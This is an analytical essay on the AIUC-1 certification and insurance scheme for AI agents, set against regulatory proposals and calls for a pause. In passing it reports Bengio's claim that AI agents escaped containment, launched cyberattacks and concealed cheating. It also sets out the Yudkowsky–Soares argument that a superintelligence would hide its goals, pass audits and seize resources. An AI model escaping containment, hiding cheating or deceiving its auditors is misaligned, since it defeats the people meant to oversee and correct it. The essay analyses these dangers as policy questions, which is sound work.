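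Insurers did learn, but it took them about two decades. Trout cites the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI risks in a way that makes companies safer. Trout replies that even crude prices can help, because a premium that grows with a company's size or the scale of its deployment discourages excessive activity. That is true, but such a premium gives the company no reason to choose the safer of two designs. AIUC replies more convincingly that it starts with technical tests, which most cyber insurers lacked at first.

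### What AIUC-1 requires

*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial authorities), includes all the requirements and controls in AIUC's standard. The 15 July release has 51 active requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Each requirement has more specific controls. For an agent that issues refunds, for example, a company can list the payment tools the agent may use, cap the number or value of its transactions and log every call. Outside testers then try to get the agent to issue a refund it shouldn't.

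Only six of the 51 requirements call for third-party testing at least every three months. These six cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's scope, customer-defined risks, invented answers and tool misuse. Stan's report, repeated earlier, that every requirement includes quarterly outside tests overstates the testing. Some requirements are optional, including human review of high-risk outputs and a way for people to intervene in real time.

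The two requirements on society are closest to the catastrophes Kvist worries about. They ask a company to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Neither is among the six requirements that call for outside tests. A customer-service company that relies on its model supplier's guardrails may be able to do little more than document them, but the standard therefore tests how a company handles refunds more rigorously than it tests guardrails against bioweapons.

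AIUC revises the standard often. In early 2026 it merged two requirements into others, and the July release followed. Accredited outside firms now check a company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC can move quickly partly because it builds on work that slower institutions had already done. Goldman reported that AIUC-1 draws on the EU AI Act, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

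The best figures on results come from Kvist, who said in the joint interview that certain attacks succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round of testing, and that fixes often cut this rate by 90%. A drop from 25% to 2.5% is a real improvement. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in about 10 attempts before the fixes, and a 92% chance in about 100 attempts afterward. That would deter a casual user, but an automated attacker can make 100 attempts in minutes.

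Kvist's 25% is also the upper end for particular attacks, and companies fix the failures testers have just shown them, so the drop probably overstates how much safer an agent becomes against attacks nobody has tried. To show that certification reduces harm, AIUC would need to compare losses at certified companies with losses at similar uncertified ones. It will have some of that data as claims arrive, and publishing it would support Kvist's argument better than the example of Franklin does.

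### The first policies

ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices and voice agents, announced on 11 February 2026 that it was the first company with an active insurance policy based on AIUC-1. According to TBPN Digest, the policy covers financial loss from invented answers, leaked data and unauthorised advice, and established insurers carry the risk.

ElevenLabs reported that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category. It didn't publish how many they failed. Even if the agents passed all 417 tests in a category, their true failure rate under the same conditions could still be about 0.7%.

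The platform runs more than three million agents, which its customers set up for their own purposes. ElevenLabs describes an agent built on it as up to 75% of the way to certification, and one customer finished the rest in four weeks. The remaining work matters because, as AIUC told the Financial Stability Board, a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a particular use is properly configured. In the same submission, AIUC warned that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence", which is a good argument against letting AIUC-1 become the only standard.

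Take-up is still small compared with Kvist's ambitions. He and Dattani named Ada, Intercom, Cognition and Recraft as early partners, and Lovable received its certificate in August 2026. Investors believe in the business. At the launch, Kvist predicted that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030. By comparison, cyber insurance brings in roughly $15 billion a year worldwide after more than 25 years.

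The op-ed has a better example of the market moving quickly. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and within months OpenAI and others made similar promises. Adobe, which the op-ed lists among the followers, had gone first. Competition spread a costly promise faster than a legislature would have. But the promise determines who pays for an infringement, and its spread doesn't show whether infringements became rarer.

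Kvist told the Cosmos Institute that he works on "underwriting frontier AI systems", but the policies announced so far cover ordinary business failures of products such as voice agents and coding tools. None is known to cover a frontier developer's liability for a catastrophe. The $50 million maximum that Coverager reported at the launch is a thirtieth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors to settle one copyright case.

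### Insurers that exclude AI

Many insurers have tried to avoid covering AI. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reported that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims involving AI. ISO, a Verisk business that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One, CG 40 47, excludes generative AI claims from a general liability policy, including those for injury and property damage. Another, CG 40 48, excludes them only from the part of the policy that covers harms such as defamation.

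ISO offers these exclusions as optional additions, and each insurer decides whether to use them. A start-up that sells insurance for AI agents overstates this in a notice on Y Combinator's site, claiming that ISO is making the exclusions the default. The start-up benefits if buyers think they have no other cover.

Where insurers haven't added an exclusion, coverage can be just as uncertain. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warns that conventional policies weren't built for AI agents and that disputes may already be forming. Such disputes can last for years. The pharmaceutical company Merck lost about $1.4 billion in the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. Its property insurers argued that a war exclusion applied, and the parties settled only in 2024.

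Kvist and Dattani expected insurers to separate AI risk from ordinary policies, as they did with cyber risk, and the exclusions fit that forecast. The exclusions should also bring AIUC customers. But they are poor evidence for the flywheel, because they apply to careful and reckless companies alike. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC ties both the price and the availability of its cover to audit results, as the theory requires. So far a few specialists are doing this, while large insurers have been seeking permission to exclude AI risk.

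### Were the standards faster than the law?

AIUC-1 has changed faster than any statute. But the laws aimed at frontier developers arrived sooner than Kvist's criticism of legislation would suggest.

| Rules | Written | In effect | Who must follow them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Launched July 2025, revised in early 2026 and July 2026 | When a company signs up | Companies that choose certification |
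| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Proposed 2021, law in 2024 | August 2025 for new models, with EU enforcement from August 2026 | Developers of those models |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Proposed 2021, law in 2024 | First set for August 2026; the later dates are December 2027 and August 2028 | Suppliers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and credit |
| California's frontier AI law | Introduced and signed in 2025 | January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models |

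Delays to AI laws in the EU and Colorado support Kvist's argument, because companies that use AI in hiring or lending had a private standard before those laws took effect. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the EU's high-risk rules, and both Parliament and the member states backed the later dates in the table. Colorado postponed its broad AI law, passed in 2024, before it could take effect.

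The market did not move faster than regulation for frontier developers. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply within weeks of AIUC-1's launch, and they require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's law went from introduction to signature in about nine months and took effect in January 2026, a month before ElevenLabs announced its insurance policy. California lawmakers had a head start because they had already passed a stronger bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, but AIUC also had one because it borrowed from public frameworks.

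Writing a standard quickly is also much easier than getting the riskiest companies to follow it. AIUC can add a requirement next quarter, but it will bind only the companies that have bought certificates. Dattani said that Anthropic's deputy security chief was deeply involved in shaping AIUC-1, but advising on a standard doesn't commit Anthropic to pass an audit. Frontier developers have to follow California's law whether or not their customers ask them to.

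That law requires much less technical detail, however. The largest developers must publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Trout calls it a step in the right direction. But developers largely decide what goes into their own plans, and the law doesn't require them to let testers like AIUC's try to break their models.

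## How advocates of regulation and of a pause differ from Kvist

Kvist worries about many of the same dangers as advocates of much stricter controls on AI. In the joint interview for The Cognitive Revolution, he described terrorists using AI to create a new virus and said that smarter systems might commit fraud on the scale of Enron. He disagrees with those advocates mostly about who should act first and what should happen to a company that refuses to take precautions.

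*Regulatory Markets* (2026), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, comes closest to Kvist's view. Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants binding rules for developers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task.

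| | Main harm | Who acts first | If a company refuses | Harm no one could compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kvist | Failures of AI agents now, catastrophes later | Insurers, auditors and corporate buyers | It pays more or loses customers, though catastrophe cover would be compulsory | Government covers losses above a cap |
| Hadfield and Clark | Harms that elected governments choose to target | Government, by setting outcomes | It breaks the law | Prevention, where government can define and check the outcome |
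| Bengio | Misuse of advanced AI and loss of control over it | Governments, acting together | It can't release its model | Review before release |
| Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon | Human extinction | Governments, by international agreement | States shut its project down | Nobody builds the system |

### Hadfield's regulatory markets

When Kvist praised Hadfield's idea to the Cosmos Institute, he described competing private systems that set standards, conduct audits and price risk. He left out the two most compulsory parts, which are that government has to license the private regulators and that companies have to buy their services.

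To regulate employers who use AI to screen job applicants, for example, government first sets the outcome it wants, such as hiring that doesn't put protected groups at an unjustified disadvantage. A firm that wants to regulate these employers must show that its methods achieve this outcome before it gets a licence. Each employer must then hire a licensed firm, and government keeps auditing those firms. The licensed firms can write rules and punish violations, as public regulators do, or invent new methods. A private regulator of banks, for instance, might sample transactions automatically to see how a bank's AI is performing.

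Hadfield and Clark share Kvist's complaint that legislatures struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements. But they also object to leaving standards to industry, because many of the choices are about values, such as how much risk to accept for how much benefit. They want democratically accountable people to make those choices. Their objection applies to AIUC, whose founders decided for themselves which harms to society belonged in its standard.

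A company that turns down AIUC's certificate today risks losing some customers, whereas under Hadfield and Clark's scheme a company that refused to hire a licensed regulator would be breaking the law. AIUC would itself need a licence, which it could lose if its clients' AI agents kept failing. The two proposals differ less on catastrophes, for which Kvist would make insurance compulsory. Even then, he would have government turn safeguards into rules only after they had been proven, while Hadfield and Clark would have government first decide what private regulators must achieve.

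Licensing private regulators works best where the government can count their failures. The government could compare private regulators of payment systems every month by the number of fraudulent transactions they let through. It couldn't judge regulators responsible for preventing engineered pandemics that way, because lax and strict ones would have the same record until the first pandemic. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances.

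### Binding rules for developers

Bengio, like Kvist, wants compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes and looks to nuclear power for a model. Taipei Times (2025) reported his view that compulsory liability insurance for companies using AI, with premiums tied to safety, would encourage more testing. That November he called liability insurance for AI developers "an option worth considering" and linked to a Financial Times article about his call for governments to make developers buy nuclear-style cover for catastrophes.

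Bengio also wants controls that don't depend on an insurer. According to DigiconAsia, he wants an independent gatekeeper to review powerful models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. His demands grew more urgent in September 2026, when he said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that leading companies' AI agents had recently escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. A week earlier, he had told AFP that the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026).

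In October, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). In their open letter, they also ask for AI breaches to be made public. That would help Kvist's insurers, who have few records of losses to work from.

A compulsory insurance law would act as a licence, since a developer that no insurer would cover couldn't legally operate. A public regulator, however, could weigh all the losses from a disaster, including those above the insured amount. But the regulator loses no money if it approves a dangerous model. It may also be too cautious, because people rarely blame a regulator for benefits they never received.

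Some in the industry now want more compulsory regulation than Kvist has asked for. Insurance Business reports in *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to block AI systems until independent auditors have checked them. American law requires much less. Just Security notes that California's law and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, make frontier developers disclose what their models can do but don't let regulators halt a deployment. The EU's AI Act goes further, since the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Kvist's warnings about strict top-down regulation of frontier models mostly concern laws that the United States has not passed.

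The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to treating liability and regulation as alternatives. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he agrees that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, but criticises people on the "technolibertarian right", namely the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks, for using this as an argument against regulation. His criticism applies less to Kvist, who asks for several new laws himself. But Kvist and his co-authors set up a similar opposition when they credited Franklin's success to market incentives and "not" to regulation.

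### The case for a pause

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their argument in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't read its goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built this way to have goals that nobody intended, and to hide them while people could still correct it. They think it would then take the resources it wanted, killing everyone as a side effect. Insurers and regulators both learn from accidents, but they couldn't learn from this one because nobody would survive it.

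Bengio's examples from 2026 support the claim that training can produce unintended goals, since the developers presumably didn't want agents that cheat and cover it up. The examples are weaker evidence that a system could hide its goals until it was too late, because people caught these agents.

Bourgon accepts that a superintelligence that people could steer would be enormously useful. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he says that almost all the greatest improvements in human welfare came from applying intelligence to problems. But he compares a superintelligence's advantage over us to ours over a mouse or an ant. He also thinks that anyone who controlled one would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. Liability insurance would do little against that danger, because nobody can claim compensation from a company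 more powerful than the courts.

The book proposes an international authority to monitor the chips used to train AI. Keeping more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 outside its supervision would be illegal. Just Security points out that chips are practical to control because only a handful of firms, including Nvidia and TSMC, produce the most specialised ones. Bourgon's interview covers chip tracking, limits on training, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China.

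In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the ban on systems with precursor traits would criminalise today's AI. Congress hasn't passed the bill. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

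### Why a payout can't deter extinction

Insurance makes a developer more careful only if someone expects to pay a claim. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* points out that nobody could sue over human extinction. The problem also arises in disasters far short of extinction, such as Noema's example of an AI system that kills a million people. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the harm would come to about $13 trillion, which is 800 times what the nuclear industry's scheme can pay and more than any developer could pay.

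Before the book, in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* (2023), Soares accepted much of the economic reasoning that Kvist relies on. He argued that a company that takes risks it can't pay for is in effect stealing from the people who bear them, and that compulsory insurance would normally be a good remedy. But any insurer would sell extinction cover for very little, knowing that it would never have to pay out. Soares concluded that developers would have to pay everyone they endanger before taking the risk.

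A commenter on Soares's post estimated that price by valuing the world at 20 times its yearly output, or about $2,000 trillion, and using a forecast that put the risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%. AI companies would together owe about $100 billion a year for 77 years, which the richest of them could perhaps afford. At a 10% risk, which Soares says most people working on the problem would regard as a minimum, the bill would be about $2.6 trillion a year, so far above any company's revenue that charging it would amount to a ban.

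The extinction objection is therefore decisive against relying on payouts, but a charge paid in advance, like the one government could make for a backstop, would still give developers a reason to take care. Officials would have to get the probability roughly right, because the two figures above differ by a factor of 26, enough to make the charge either an effective ban or an ordinary business expense. Another commenter worried about giving lawmakers that much discretion to penalise people for harm they hadn't yet caused. Soares conceded to the commenter who had estimated the price that the proposal was underspecified. He doubts that the world could run such a scheme, and he supports a global shutdown enforced by states, though he doesn't expect that to work either.

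Audits might still make extinction less likely, as the Hacker News reply on frontpage suggested, if the danger causes smaller accidents first. An insurer that has paid claims for a cyberattack by an escaped agent will demand better containment, which might prevent a worse escape. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system that behaves well until it no longer has to. Such a system would pass its audits and generate no claims, so its developer would get the lowest premium.

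### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Kvist and his co-founders warn in their essay that China could dominate the century if the West slows down unilaterally. According to Asia Insurance Post, Anthropic also sees a danger in one company stopping alone, because its rivals would race ahead, but says a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing". It concludes that companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, would have to stop together.

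The founders' warning is a reasonable objection to the Sanders-Casar bill, because an American law can't stop a Chinese developer. It doesn't apply to the agreement Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon want, which would include China. Against that proposal, Kvist would need to argue that the United States and China won't agree, or that one of them could cheat undetected. Both are serious possibilities. Better algorithms might let a small, hidden data centre do what now takes a huge one, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit on chips.

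Kvist himself fears that a country might attack a rival pre-emptively. That is a reason to try for limits anyway, because limits that each side could verify would make such an attack less tempting.

Companies might also agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, with support from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk, according to The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026). But competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, so even a voluntary slowdown may need government to act first. Marcus quotes Senator Josh Hawley, who ridiculed giving AI companies an exemption as a "reward" for their warnings.

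Kvist also argues that a serious accident would itself stop progress and, as he told the Cosmos Institute, threaten America's lead. That won't reassure anyone who thinks humanity might not recover from the first serious accident. Nuclear power also didn't stop at once after Three Mile Island. American utilities kept finishing reactors they had already started, and the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. If AI followed the same course, a disaster would scare off new investment while developers finished the models they had already started.

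### Where the plans fit together

Kvist could keep most of his scheme under much stricter laws. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that governments license independent verifiers and that Congress prepare a backstop modelled on the one for nuclear power. A commentator in Insurance Business expects mandatory audits to help insurers. A licensing authority could use auditors' test results to decide whether a developer may release a model, and insurers could then charge for the remaining risk.

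A pause on training more capable models would still leave millions of existing agents to certify and insure. It might even make insurers' work easier, because their test results and claims records would stay relevant for longer if the underlying models stopped changing every few months.

Kvist disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether it is good for faster adoption to fund stronger AI models. He told the Cosmos Institute that "security creates confidence that drives adoption and funds progress." When a bank buys a certified agent, part of the money goes to the company whose model the agent runs on, which spends heavily on training a stronger one. Kvist counts this as a benefit of certification. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a perfectly behaved refund chatbot helps pay for the system they want to prevent.
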